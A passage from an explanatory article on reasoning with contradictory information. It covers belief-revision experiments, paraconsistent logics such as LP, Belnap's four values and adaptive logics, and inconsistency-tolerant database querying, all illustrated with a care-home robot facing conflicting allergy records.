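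In the second experiment, the 20 participants accepted only 49% of the remaining events in such causal chains, but 94% when the three events were unrelated, such as a creak in a closet, a dripping tap and a lawn sprinkler. General distrust of the stories does not explain this difference, because it would also have affected the unrelated events. Acceptance also depended on which event in a chain had not happened. People accepted only 18% of the other events when the first had not happened, but 80% when only the last had not happened.

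Elio and Pelletier had found something similar. When a contradiction removed the support for a further conclusion, participants marked that conclusion as uncertain in 81% of their choices, even though they could have kept it without inconsistency. Both results are evidence against the view that people keep every belief they can. But someone who believed that the shelf collapsed because of the book has good reason to reconsider whether it collapsed after learning that there was no book. A more sophisticated principle of minimal change could allow people to drop beliefs that have lost their support.

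### How much do people change?

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, classed most revisions in three studies as non-minimal. Each participant worked through nine everyday problems. In one, drinks that contain sugar give you energy, and this drink contains sugar but does not give you energy.

| Study | Participants | Task | Revisions classed as non-minimal |
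|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the contradiction | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Read an explanation, then revise the statements | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | The same, with rules about particular cases | 67% |

The first two percentages depend on a debatable way of classifying revisions. In those studies, the researchers counted a change to the fact as minimal and a change to a rule as non-minimal, reasoning that rules contain more information. Someone who stops believing that sugary drinks give you energy can no longer draw that conclusion about any other drink, whereas a mistake about the sugar in this drink affects only this drink.

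Formal theories need not count changes in this way. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that one established method, kernel revision, would accept giving up either the rule or the fact. Elio and Pelletier point out that theories based on possible situations would even treat denying the rule as the smaller change. At first, you believe that the drink contains sugar and gives you energy. In the closest situation that fits the new information, the drink still contains sugar but gives you no energy, which makes the rule false. The figures of 83% and 86% therefore show that people prefer to change rules, but not that they change more than necessary.

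The third study is better evidence because the researchers counted the changes directly. They replaced each general rule with four specific ones, such as "If orange juice contains sugar, then orange juice gives Tom energy". The others covered cola and another person, Sarah. Participants then learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy. Changing one statement would have restored consistency, but participants changed an average of 2.14 in problems of this type. The average was 2.87 in problems with twice as many rules, where one change was still enough. It rose to 3.81 when the new information conflicted with two of the rules.

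The explanation that the researchers supplied could account for some of the extra changes. In the problem about Tom, they explained that a sugary drink may not give energy to a person with a metabolic disorder. If Tom has such a disorder, cola will probably not give him energy either, so it makes sense to change that rule too. The researchers would have needed a comparison group that saw only the contradiction to separate its effect from that of the explanation. They also counted an altered rule the same as a deleted one, although adding an exception for Tom preserves most of the rule.

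The percentages also leave out people who did not repair the contradiction. In the third study, about 13% of responses were still inconsistent after revision, in some cases because the participant had kept every statement. The researchers excluded these responses because they could not classify them as minimal or non-minimal. Some of these participants may have been willing to tolerate the contradiction, while others may have been confused or careless.

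People mostly repaired or reinterpreted the contradictions that researchers showed them, even if everyone who did neither was tolerating the contradiction. But the repair experiments usually asked people to revise their beliefs and presented the new information as certain. Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that people are reluctant to change their beliefs and often reject, ignore or reinterpret conflicting information. Their own experiments begin after a person has overcome that reluctance.

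### Explaining a contradiction away

Explaining a contradiction can make people worse at detecting it afterwards. Byrne (2012), in *Latest results*, reports five studies by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird that found this effect. It did not appear in comparison groups who thought about the same statements but judged which events were more surprising, so spending time on the statements was not enough to produce it.

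Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's explanation is that people had begun to read the general statements as defaults. Someone who has decided that a sugary drink usually gives you energy no longer sees a conflict when one doesn't. If the rule does have exceptions, this person has understood it better and hasn't overlooked anything.

*Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency* and the later experiments describe how people find plausible explanations for a contradiction, but these explanations can be false. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this research, warns that people may overlook an inconsistency once they have a plausible explanation, true or not. They then lose a sign that one of their beliefs needs checking.

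Suppose a nurse in the care home believes the hospital's record that Ana is allergic to penicillin, and also believes that people with this allergy react to the drug. She then learns that Ana took penicillin last winter without any reaction. She might assume that the dose was too small. She would then see no conflict to investigate, and might also dismiss the family doctor's record when it arrives. But if the hospital made a mistake, the missing reaction was the first sign of it, and Ana will go on being denied a drug that she could safely take.

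## Can a logic use contradictory premises without proving everything?

The care-home robot has no explanation that would remove the contradiction between Ana's two records, so it needs a way to reason while it holds both. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a rule against drawing any conclusions from a contradiction. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, recalls Alan Turing's reply that people could obey this rule and still reach any conclusion they liked, without going through the contradiction.

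In the four-line proof about Ben's sugar, for example, no line contains the sentence "Ana is allergic and Ana is not allergic". The proof uses the hospital's record in one step and the family doctor's in another, so a ban on explosion alone would not stop it. A paraconsistent logic has to give up at least one of the proof's ordinary steps.

### Which step to give up

Line c of the proof uses *addition* to go from "Ana is allergic" to "Ana is allergic or Ben is to get sugar". Line d uses disjunctive syllogism.

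A logician who wants to keep disjunctive syllogism can restrict addition instead. Hewitt (2008) takes this approach in *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic Reasoning*. The restriction blocks some useful inferences. Suppose a rule covers anyone allergic to penicillin or latex. Without addition, a robot that has only Ana's penicillin allergy on record cannot apply the rule in the obvious way.

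The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski took another approach in 1948 with *discussive logic*, the first formal paraconsistent logic. It treats the premises as contributions to a discussion. Each participant's opinions are consistent, and a sentence holds in the discussion if it is true according to at least one participant. In the care home, "Ana is allergic or Ben is to get sugar" is true according to the hospital, and "Ana is not allergic" is true according to the doctor. Neither accepts both sentences, so neither has to accept that Ben is to get sugar.

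Keeping the sources apart also blocks useful inferences. If the hospital reports that Ben is diabetic and a dietician supplies the rule about sugar, it may not follow from any one participant's statements that Ben should get no sugar. Jaśkowski therefore added a conditional that means "if some participant states A, then B". With this conditional, the rule applies no matter who reported the diabetes. But if one participant asserts the single sentence "Ana is allergic and Ana is not allergic", everything still follows.

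Most of the best-known paraconsistent logics let the robot combine information from all its sources, and reject disjunctive syllogism.

### Three truth values

The simplest of these logics is LP, short for "logic of paradox", which Priest (1979), in *The logic of paradox*, introduced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Florencio Asenjo had already proposed a logic of this kind in his doctoral dissertation. In LP a sentence can be true, false, or both. Its values combine as follows:

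| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| both | true | both | both | true |
| both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | both | true | false | both |
| false | false | true | false | false |

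The rows without "both" are the same as in classical logic. The others follow fuzzy logic, with "both" halfway between false and true. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, and "A or B" takes the higher.

A sentence is *at least true* if its value is "true" or "both". An argument is valid in LP if the conclusion is at least true whenever all the premises are. Explosion is invalid in LP because, when A is "both" and B is "false", A and "not A" are at least true but B is not. In the four-line proof, line c is still at least true, because "A or B" is also "both". The step to line d is invalid, because it goes from sentences that are at least true to one that is false.

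LP has the same logical truths as classical logic and differs only in which arguments are valid. One of those truths is "if A and not A, then B", where "if X, then Y" means "not X, or Y". *Logic of paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that explosion is a theorem of LP but not a valid rule of inference.

Priest is a dialetheist, so he thinks the value "both" can describe how things really are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the values can instead represent what somebody is committed to believing. The robot could use LP in this way without supposing that a contradiction is true of Ana's body.

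### What LP does to the care home

Reading "if" as "not, or" turns rule 3 into "Ana is not allergic, or penicillin is to be withheld from her". Rule 5 becomes "Ben is not diabetic, or he is to get no sugar". Here are two ways to make all five sentences in the knowledge base at least true:

| Basic sentence | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | both | both |
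| Penicillin is to be withheld from Ana | false | false |
| Ben is diabetic | true | both |
| Ben is to get no sugar | true | false |

In the first assignment, "Ben is to get sugar" is false, so the robot can no longer prove it from Ana's records. But "Ben is to get no sugar" is false in the second assignment, so the robot can't prove that either. Although nobody has questioned Ben's diabetes, LP allows him to be both diabetic and not diabetic. In that case, "Ben is not diabetic" is true as well as false, which is enough to satisfy rule 5 whatever he eats.

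The robot has also lost *modus ponens*, the rule that lets it infer B from A and "if A, then B". When "if" means "not, or", modus ponens is disjunctive syllogism in another form, so LP cannot keep one without the other. The robot no longer makes absurd inferences about Ben, but it also can't use his dietary rule, which is a serious loss for a system that works by applying rules to facts.

LP does let the robot prove the weaker claim that either Ben is to get no sugar or he both is and is not diabetic. This is an instance of a general result in *In Contradiction* (Priest, 2006) that whenever a conclusion follows classically, LP can prove that either the conclusion or some particular contradiction holds. To conclude that Ben is to get no sugar, the robot needs grounds for dismissing the contradiction.

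### Belnap's computer

The philosopher Nuel Belnap had a machine like the robot in mind when he proposed a four-valued logic in 1977. He imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several sources, any of which may be mistaken. He did not want a minor inconsistency in its data to lead it to irrelevant conclusions. The values record what the sources have told the computer:

| Value | What the sources have told the computer | Example |
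|---|---|---|
| True | At least one asserts the sentence and none denies it | Ben is diabetic |
| False | At least one denies the sentence and none asserts it | Ben is not diabetic |
| Both | At least one asserts the sentence and at least one denies it | Ana is allergic to penicillin |
| Neither | None asserts or denies the sentence | Ben is left-handed |

A computer that answers "both" about Ana's allergy accurately reports a disagreement. The value "neither" lets it distinguish a disagreement from a lack of information, which isn't possible in LP.

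Some combinations look odd at first. "Ana is allergic to penicillin and Ben is left-handed" joins a sentence with the value "both" to one with the value "neither", and the result is "false". The doctor has denied the first half, which in effect denies the whole sentence. No source has asserted the whole sentence, because none has said whether Ben is left-handed. If "or" replaces "and", the result is "true", because the hospital has asserted the first half and nobody has denied the second.

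The four values are not enough if several of these computers report to another one. Suppose each care home in a chain has a computer that reports to the head office's computer, and one replies "true" about a shared patient while another replies "both". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains that recording this combination as "both" would lose information. The head office's computer could receive any combination of the four answers, so its logic needs 16 values.

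Belnap's logic also rejects disjunctive syllogism, so it doesn't restore Ben's rule. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a summary from TPTP, which collects test problems for theorem provers, notes that the logic has no conditional and jokes that it is "not very useful". The logic is better at recording who disagrees about what than at applying rules, although researchers have since proposed a Belnap computer that consults a language model.

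### A different meaning for "if"

One way to restore modus ponens is to treat "if" as a separate connective instead of reading "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". Relevant logics, which Belnap and Alan Ross Anderson pioneered, do this. In these logics, "if A, then B" can be a logical truth only if A and B share some content, so "if Ana is and is not allergic, then Ben is to get sugar" is not a logical truth.

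With a relevant conditional in rules 3 and 5, modus ponens works even where the information is inconsistent. The robot can conclude that Ben is to get no sugar. It can also conclude that penicillin is to be withheld from Ana, because the hospital's record triggers rule 3 and the doctor's record does not block it. This seemingly cautious result depends on which rules somebody has written. If the knowledge base also had the rule "if Ana is not allergic, do not withhold penicillin", the robot would conclude that penicillin both is and is not to be withheld.

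A new conditional does not repair every argument that uses disjunctive syllogism. Priest considers such a conditional essential, but says attempts to rebuild classical mathematics with one have not been very encouraging. The most ambitious attempt, Robert Meyer's reconstruction of number theory, failed.

### Assuming as few contradictions as possible

The robot has no reason to suspect a contradiction about Ben. *Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, let a reasoner use all the classical rules until a contradiction interferes. An adaptive logic has three parts: a set of rules that always hold, a list of "abnormalities" (usually contradictions) that the reasoner assumes are absent, and a strategy for withdrawing conclusions when an abnormality appears.

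The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a short argument in symbols. In the care home, an argument of the same form could start from these sentences:

1. Ana wears a red wristband.
2. If Ana wears a red wristband, she has a drug allergy.
3. If Ana has a drug allergy, she is allergic to penicillin.
4. Ana is not allergic to penicillin.
5. Ana is allergic to penicillin, or a new soap caused her rash.

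The robot might first infer from sentences 4 and 5 that the soap caused the rash. This step is disjunctive syllogism, so it holds only if there is no contradiction about Ana's penicillin allergy. The robot then infers from sentences 1 to 3 that she is allergic to penicillin. This contradicts sentence 4, so the robot withdraws its conclusion about the soap. It can't simply trust the newer conclusion, because that rests on similar assumptions about the wristband and the drug allergy.

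In default logic, a conclusion disappears when new facts arrive. Here the robot had all five sentences from the start and withdrew a conclusion only because it had reasoned further. People often do the same when they work out the consequences of what they already believe.

Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, applies Batens's idea to the three truth values. The method has four steps:

1. Find every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true.
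2. For each assignment, list the basic sentences whose value is "both".
3. Discard an assignment if another one has a shorter list made up entirely of sentences from the first list.
4. Accept the conclusions that are at least true in all the remaining assignments.

This method minimizes contradictions much as circumscription minimizes exceptions. In the care home example, every assignment must give "Ana is allergic" the value "both", because the premises include that sentence and its negation. The premises don't require any other basic sentence to have that value, so the remaining assignments are those in which only Ana's allergy is contradictory.

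In all of these assignments, "Ben is diabetic" is simply true, so "Ben is not diabetic" is false. Rule 5 can then hold only if Ben is to get no sugar, so the robot can draw this conclusion, which it couldn't do in LP. "Withhold penicillin from Ana" still doesn't follow. "Ana is not allergic" is at least true, which is enough to make Rule 3 at least true, so some of the remaining assignments make "penicillin is to be withheld" true and others make it false.

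If a clerk then adds "Ben is not diabetic", the records also become contradictory about whether Ben is diabetic, and the conclusion about sugar no longer follows. A contradiction about another resident's diet would not remove that conclusion. Minimally inconsistent LP is therefore nonmonotonic, but a new contradiction removes only conclusions that depend on the sentences involved.

The method doesn't always trace the inconsistency to a single statement. Suppose the doctor's record had read "penicillin is not to be withheld from Ana". There would then be two ways to keep contradictions to a minimum. Either Ana is both allergic and not allergic, or penicillin both is and is not to be withheld from her. Neither list of contradictions contains the other, so the robot has to allow for both possibilities. Ben's rule works in either case.

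The method draws more conclusions than LP, but Priest proved that it implies everything only when LP does. For sentences with "all" and "some", the proof in *In Contradiction* works only if the language has a finite number of predicates and no function symbols.

If some contradictions are true, minimally inconsistent LP can still lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. For example, the premise "either Ana both is and is not allergic, or the kitchen is on fire" implies, on its own, that the kitchen is on fire, because that avoids a contradiction. Once the premises also include Ana's two records, this conclusion no longer follows. Priest accepts such risks as part of everyday reasoning, which relies on many inferences that do not guarantee their conclusions.

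### Marking sentences as safe

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa started another family of systems, now called *logics of formal inconsistency*. These logics have a symbol, usually a small circle, for "this sentence behaves consistently". A contradiction alone does not imply every sentence, but A, not A and °A together do.

The circle marks the sentences about which the robot can reason classically. Suppose staff have checked Ben's diagnosis against a blood test and marked "Ben is diabetic" as consistent. The robot may then use disjunctive syllogism on that sentence, even with "if" read as "not, or", and conclude that he is to get no sugar. Nobody would mark "Ana is allergic" as consistent while her records conflict, so the robot cannot apply rule 3 to it.

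In da Costa's logic C₁, °A is short for ¬(A ∧ ¬A), which denies that A is contradictory. This formula works as a marker only because it is not a general law in C₁. In LP it is a logical truth, so it holds for every sentence, including contradictory ones, and can't pick out the safe ones. Markers in C₁ also carry over to compound sentences, so if A and B are both marked, the robot can treat "A and B" as marked too.

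A logic of formal inconsistency differs from an adaptive logic mainly in that somebody has to supply the markers, and supply them correctly. An adaptive logic treats every sentence as consistent until there is evidence against it. With markers, if a clerk enters "Ben is not diabetic" and leaves the old marker in place, every sentence follows again, including that Ana can safely take penicillin. A cautious programmer might prefer markers for a few carefully checked facts and an adaptive logic for thousands of ordinary ones.

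The logics give these results on the care home:

| Logic | No sugar for Ben? | Sugar for Ben? | Withhold Ana's penicillin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| LP | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| A relevant logic with its own "if" | Follows | Does not follow | Follows |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |
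| C₁, with Ben's diabetes marked and "if" read as "not, or" | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |

C₁ also has its own conditional, which obeys modus ponens. A programmer who used it for rule 3 would not need any markers to get the instruction to withhold penicillin.

### Is human reasoning paraconsistent?

Supporters of paraconsistent logic often appeal to how people reason. People have inconsistent beliefs, but they do not infer everything from them, and it would be absurd if they did. Supporters conclude that the logic of human reasoning must be paraconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Mark Colyvan. In classical logic, Russell's contradiction in set theory would have provided a very short proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unproved conjectures in mathematics, but nobody tried to publish that proof.

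Harman objects that this argument confuses implication, a relation between sentences that logic describes, with inference, a change in what somebody believes that logic does not determine. Suppose someone believes that today is Sunday and that the bakery is closed on Sundays. These beliefs imply that the bakery is closed today. But if she walks past and sees customers inside, she should probably conclude that it isn't Sunday or that the opening hours have changed. She also has no reason to work through the endless trivial consequences of her beliefs. If people need not infer everything their beliefs imply, their failure to do so doesn't show that the implications are absent.

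According to a related argument, only a paraconsistent logic allows theories such as Bohr's to be inconsistent without being trivial. Michael (2016), in *On a "most telling" argument for paraconsistent logic*, finds this argument ambiguous. If "not trivial" means that physicists did not accept every sentence, a classical logician can agree. If it means that the theory did not imply every sentence, the argument assumes its conclusion. Michael sees the underlying question as whether logic describes good reasoning or what people are committed to.

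Supporters can restate the argument in terms of commitments or reasons rather than behaviour. According to Sgaravatti, the philosophers Colin Caret and Mark Pinder defend the principle that people have some reason, though not a decisive one, to believe whatever their beliefs imply. If explosion is valid, anyone with inconsistent beliefs then has some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Pinder finds this absurd and blames explosion. Caret argues that explosion's invalidity may best explain why competent thinkers with inconsistent beliefs do not infer everything.

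Sgaravatti replies that the principle is less plausible than it looks. It implies that people have some reason to keep any belief they already hold, which is a minority view among philosophers. It also implies that they have reasons to believe consequences they have never noticed. Sgaravatti argues that even if the principle is true, the reasons that come from an inconsistency are "inert", because nobody who tried to use them would end up with a justified belief. This would explain why sensible people do not use explosion, even if it is valid.

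The behavioural evidence fits both sides. The people who said that whales have no hair had usually not noticed any contradiction, so they had no occasion to infer anything from it. People who do notice one tend to repair or reinterpret it. Researchers could learn more from people who knowingly keep two conflicting reports. If these people used disjunctive syllogism freely on other topics but refused to use it on the disputed one, they would be reasoning much as they would under an adaptive logic. Even then, a follower of Harman could say that they were choosing sensibly which classical implications to act on.

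Harman's distinction is less useful to a programmer. A person can recognise that a conclusion follows and still not believe it, but if a program adds every consequence it finds to its knowledge base, its logic determines what it will infer. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes an early suggestion, made by Shapiro and Wand in 1976, that an implication in a question-answering system is also a sort of instruction and ought to be a useful rule of inference. By that standard, the implication from Ana's records to Ben's sugar is a bad one.

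The programmer could still keep classical logic as the theory of what follows from what, and add a separate procedure to choose which inferences the program makes. Sgaravatti suggests that Wittgenstein could have improved his rule by forbidding only conclusions that do not follow from any consistent part of the premises. A program with such a procedure would not infer everything from a contradiction. It would draw the same conclusions whether we called the procedure a paraconsistent logic or a sensible way to use a classical one.

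### Are these logics too weak?

Mathematicians depend on disjunctive syllogism, and so does anyone who looks for their keys in the car after not finding them in their coat. Classical logicians object that a logic without this rule is too weak to be useful. This is a good objection to using plain LP in the care home, where the robot could not apply a simple dietary rule.

This objection has much less force against minimally inconsistent LP, which gives exactly the same conclusions as classical logic when the premises are consistent. When they are inconsistent, classical logic proves more, but only because it proves every sentence. The remaining drawback is that some conclusions are provisional. A mathematician can normally rely on a valid proof forever, but the robot may have to withdraw "Ben is to get no sugar" after finding a contradiction in his records. The robot can't always rule this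 out in advance, since no general method can check every first-order knowledge base for consistency.

Priest defends the assumption of consistency by pointing to its success in everyday reasoning. Suppose you know that a friend is either at home or in the supermarket, and you find that she is not in the supermarket. You go to her house, and she is there. If true contradictions were common, this kind of reasoning would often go wrong, but it rarely does.

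Priest also works out how much certainty a reasoner can lose. Let P stand for the premises of the argument joined by "and", and let C be its conclusion. Then

Pr(C) ≥ Pr(P) − Pr(P and not P)

where Pr is the probability that a rational person would assign. Unlike standard probability theory, this version allows a contradiction to have a probability above zero. If the premises about Ben are 95% likely and the chance of a contradiction in them is 1%, the probability that he is to get no sugar is at least 94%.

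But Priest's argument is about contradictions in the world, whereas the robot has to deal with contradictions in its records, which are much more common. The robot can assume consistency more safely when clerks make few mistakes and sources rarely disagree. The assumption would be reasonable for a hand-checked knowledge base such as SUMO, whose developers found only a few contradictions a year, but risky for a database newly assembled from several hospitals' records.

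### Is it still negation?

Another classical objection is that these logics change the meaning of "not". Saying that Ana is not allergic is meant to rule out that she is. If "Ana is allergic" and "Ana is not allergic" can both be at least true, "not" no longer rules anything out, and two people who appear to contradict each other may not be disagreeing.

A defender of LP can reply that its rule for "not" is the ordinary one. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. The classical logician adds that no sentence can be both true and false, but this claim about truth and falsity is not part of the rule for "not". The objection has even less force against Belnap's values, which describe what sources have said, because everyone agrees that a computer can receive both a report and its denial.

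People still need some way to rule things out. Priest distinguishes accepting "not A" from *rejecting* A, which means refusing to believe it, and argues that nobody can rationally accept and reject the same sentence. Someone who accepts "A or B" and rejects A should accept B. This replaces disjunctive syllogism when there is no contradiction. In da Costa's logics, a speaker can instead say "not A, and A behaves consistently", which comes much closer to classical negation. If anyone then asserts A, every sentence follows.

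If a skin test confirmed Ana's allergy, the care home's staff could add the result to the knowledge base as a sixth sentence. But "Ana is allergic" would still have the value "both" in LP, because the doctor's record would still be there. Rule 3 would remain unusable in both LP and minimally inconsistent LP. Someone would have to reject the doctor's record and remove it from the knowledge base for the test to settle the matter.

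## What can be safely concluded from the consistent parts of a contradictory knowledge base?

A program can keep all the rules of classical logic but apply them only to consistent parts of its knowledge base, whereas paraconsistent logics change the rules themselves. A program that does this never uses Ana's two records in the same proof, so it cannot use the four-line argument to conclude that Ben is to get sugar.

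### Maximal consistent subsets

A knowledge base usually has many consistent parts, some of them tiny, so this approach needs a way to choose among them. Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises*, used those that leave out as little as possible. A *maximal consistent subset* is a consistent part of a knowledge base that would become inconsistent if it included any other sentence from the knowledge base. The care home's five sentences have two such subsets:

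| Sentences in the subset | Record on Ana | Does "no sugar for Ben" follow? | Does "withhold penicillin from Ana" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Allergic (hospital) | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Not allergic (family doctor) | Yes | No |

Sentences 4 and 5 don't conflict with anything, so both subsets contain them and the robot can apply Ben's dietary rule as usual. Rule 3 is also in both subsets, but only the hospital's record triggers it. Neither subset implies that Ben is to get sugar.

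Rescher and Manor call a conclusion *inevitable* if it follows from every maximal consistent subset, and *weak* if it follows from at least one. If every sentence in the knowledge base is entered as a default, these are respectively the sceptical and credulous conclusions of default logic. Rescher and Manor were satisfied with neither, because weak conclusions can contradict each other, as "Ana is allergic" and "Ana is not allergic" do, and the inevitable ones may leave out too much. As a compromise, they preferred some of the subsets and accepted whatever follows from all the preferred ones.

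*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) discusses several further compromises, including "Argued" consequence, under which a conclusion holds if it follows from some maximal consistent subset and its negation follows from none. In the care home, this lets the robot conclude "withhold penicillin", because neither subset implies the opposite. If someone added the rule "if Ana is not allergic, do not withhold penicillin", the second subset would imply the opposite, and the robot could no longer draw that conclusion.

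Cyc's microtheories are also separate contexts for reasoning, but engineers draw their boundaries in advance, whereas maximal consistent subsets depend on which sentences happen to conflict. In either case, some problems require information from more than one part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method for this called *chunk and permeate*, and applies it to early calculus, in which an infinitely small number had to be both zero and non-zero. To find the slope of x², a mathematician works out

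((x + d)² − x²) / d = 2x + d

which is legitimate only if d is not zero, and then sets d to zero to get 2x. In chunk and permeate, one part of the theory contains the assumption that d is not zero and another the assumption that it is. Only the result 2x + d passes between them, so the two assumptions never meet. The method depends on somebody deciding correctly what may pass.

### Repairs of a database

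A maximal consistent subset can leave out a rule as easily as a fact. In a database, the facts are usually more doubtful than the rules, because designers can check a few dozen rules, such as "each resident has only one room", far more carefully than clerks can check thousands of entries. *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) defined consistent answers in terms of the possible repaired versions of a database. The simplest kind of *repair* keeps every rule and deletes only facts, and no deleted fact could be restored without causing a contradiction.

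The difference between maximal consistent subsets and repairs matters when a conflict involves a rule. If the doctor's record on Ana had read "penicillin is not to be withheld", it would have conflicted with the hospital's record and rule 3 taken together. Dropping any one of the three would restore consistency, so there would be three maximal consistent subsets, one of them without rule 3. There would be only two repairs, because a repair must keep rule 3.

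Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* illustrates the idea with a table of suppliers. Supplier S1 has a status of 20. Supplier S2 should appear once but has two rows, one with a status of 10 and the other with 15. Deleting either row gives a repair. S2 has a lower status than S1 in both repairs, so the database can give that answer even though it cannot report S2's exact status.

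The program considers these deletions without carrying them out. *Inconsistency-Tolerant Querying of Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, by Bienvenu and Bourgaux, gives several reasons for leaving the data unchanged. Finding the faulty facts can take a long time, and deleting every suspect fact loses too much information. A system that draws on outside sources may also lack permission to change them.

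Adding a missing fact is sometimes a more natural repair than deleting an existing one. If every resident with an allergy must have a care plan, and Ana's plan is missing, a program could restore consistency by deleting the record of her allergy or by adding a plan. Wijsen points out that when missing facts are the more likely cause of an inconsistency, repairs can be defined to minimize deletions.

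### Three ways to answer a question

A program with several possible repairs needs a policy for answering questions. Suppose one entry places Ana in room 4 and another places her in room 5. Both rooms are on the second floor. Nobody can be in two rooms at once, so there are two repairs, each of which keeps one of the entries.

As with the extensions of default logic, a sceptical answer is true in every repair and a credulous answer in at least one. There is also a more cautious kind of answer, which follows from the facts that all the repairs share. These answers are *uncontested*, because they use no fact that is involved in a conflict. (Researchers call the three methods AR, brave and IAR, in that order.)

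| Statement | Uncontested? | Sceptical? | Credulous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is diabetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is on the second floor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is in room 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Ana is in room 6 | No | No | No |

The first two methods give different results for "Ana is on the second floor." The statement follows from both repairs, but not from the facts they share, because each repair contains a different entry about her room.

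Users can combine sceptical answers without reaching a contradiction, because all of them are true in any one repair. Credulous answers can conflict with each other, so Bienvenu and Bourgaux recommend telling users that these are only potential answers. For example, a nurse who combined two credulous answers could conclude that Ana is in both rooms.

Even a sceptical answer can be false. If Ana has moved to the third floor and both entries are out of date, both repairs give the wrong floor. If Ben's diagnosis is a mistake that no other record contradicts, the robot will treat his diabetes as uncontested. The methods protect only against errors that cause conflicts, and only when at least one repair gives the right answer.

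Bienvenu and Bourgaux also work through a larger example with an *ontology*, a set of rules that defines the terms of a subject. Its rules say that professors, lecturers and research fellows are all faculty members, and that nobody can hold two of these posts. The database lists Sam in all three posts and Kim as both a professor and a lecturer. It lists Julie both as a fellow and as something that is taught, which would make her a course. There are three ways to resolve the conflict over Sam, two for Kim and two for Julie, so there are 12 repairs. Nothing contradicts Alex's entry as a fellow.

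The uncontested answer to "Who is a faculty member?" is Alex alone. The sceptical answer adds Kim and Sam, whose possible posts are all faculty posts, and the credulous answer also includes Julie. Intermediate methods limit how many alternative grounds a program may use for one answer. With one ground it finds Alex, with two it adds Kim, and with three it adds Sam.

### The cost of checking every repair

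A few conflicts can produce many repairs. If 20 residents each have two conflicting allergy records, and the conflicts are independent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 repairs. A program that checked 1,000 repairs a second would need about 17 minutes. With 40 such conflicts, it would need about 35 years.

A program can find the uncontested answers without listing the repairs. A fact is missing from some repair only if it belongs to a *minimal conflict*, a set of facts that together break the rules but no longer do if any one is removed. In the main versions of DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages for querying large databases, a minimal conflict never contains more than two facts. A program can therefore test each fact by looking for one other fact that contradicts it.

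The program can build this test into the query. To find professors, it searches for everyone with an entry as a professor and no entry as a lecturer, a fellow or a course. Ordinary database software can run this query quickly. Credulous answers are also quick to compute in DL-Lite, because any consistent set of facts that implies the answer is part of some repair.

Sceptical answers are harder to find because each repair may support the answer with different facts. Bienvenu and Bourgaux report that finding them in DL-Lite is *coNP-complete* as the number of facts grows, even for questions about a single property. For problems in coNP, the counterpart of NP, a computer can quickly verify evidence that the answer is no, which here is one repair in which the statement does not hold.

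One proof of this difficulty uses the problem of checking whether propositional sentences are consistent. For each basic sentence, the database contains one fact that labels it true and another that labels it false, and a rule forbids having both labels. Each repair keeps one label per basic sentence, so the repairs are exactly the possible labellings. The database question is whether at least one of the propositional sentences is false. If the answer is yes in every repair, no labelling makes them all true, so they are inconsistent. A fast way to find sceptical answers would therefore give a fast way to check consistency, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

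These results describe the worst case. A program answering a question about Ben's sugar can ignore the allergy records of 20 other residents. It can also use the faster methods first. Every uncontested answer is sceptical, and every sceptical answer is credulous, so only answers that are credulous but not uncontested need the slow test. For that test, *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (2022) describes a system that uses SAT solvers, programs that search efficiently for labellings that make a set of propositional sentences true.

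Richer rules can make even credulous answers hard to compute. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) notes that when complexity is measured by the size of both the rules and the data, finding credulous answers is NP-complete in EL⊥, another lightweight language, but remains easy in DL-Lite.

*Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to save time, which is to check the facts about each individual separately and in parallel. This method can miss a conflict when one person appears under two names. If the hospital had filed Ana's allergy under her maiden name, the method might never compare it with the doctor's record, even if another entry stated that both names were hers. The survey also covers programs that predict whether a set of facts is consistent instead of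 proving it. One was right up to 96% of the time on some datasets, which is good enough to pick out records for inspection but not to guarantee that the rest are consistent.

A program could also report the percentage of repairs in which a statement is true. *Combined Approximations for Uniform Operational Consistent Query Answering* (2025) studies this for a broader type of repair, which may delete both facts in a conflict. Exact percentages are very hard to compute, but random sampling can efficiently approximate them for a fixed question if every rule is like "each resident has one row". The percentage is not the probability that the statement is true. If three entries placed Ana in rooms 4, 5 and 6, each room would appear in a third of the ordinary repairs, even if a nurse had just seen her in room 4.

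### Trusting some sources more than others

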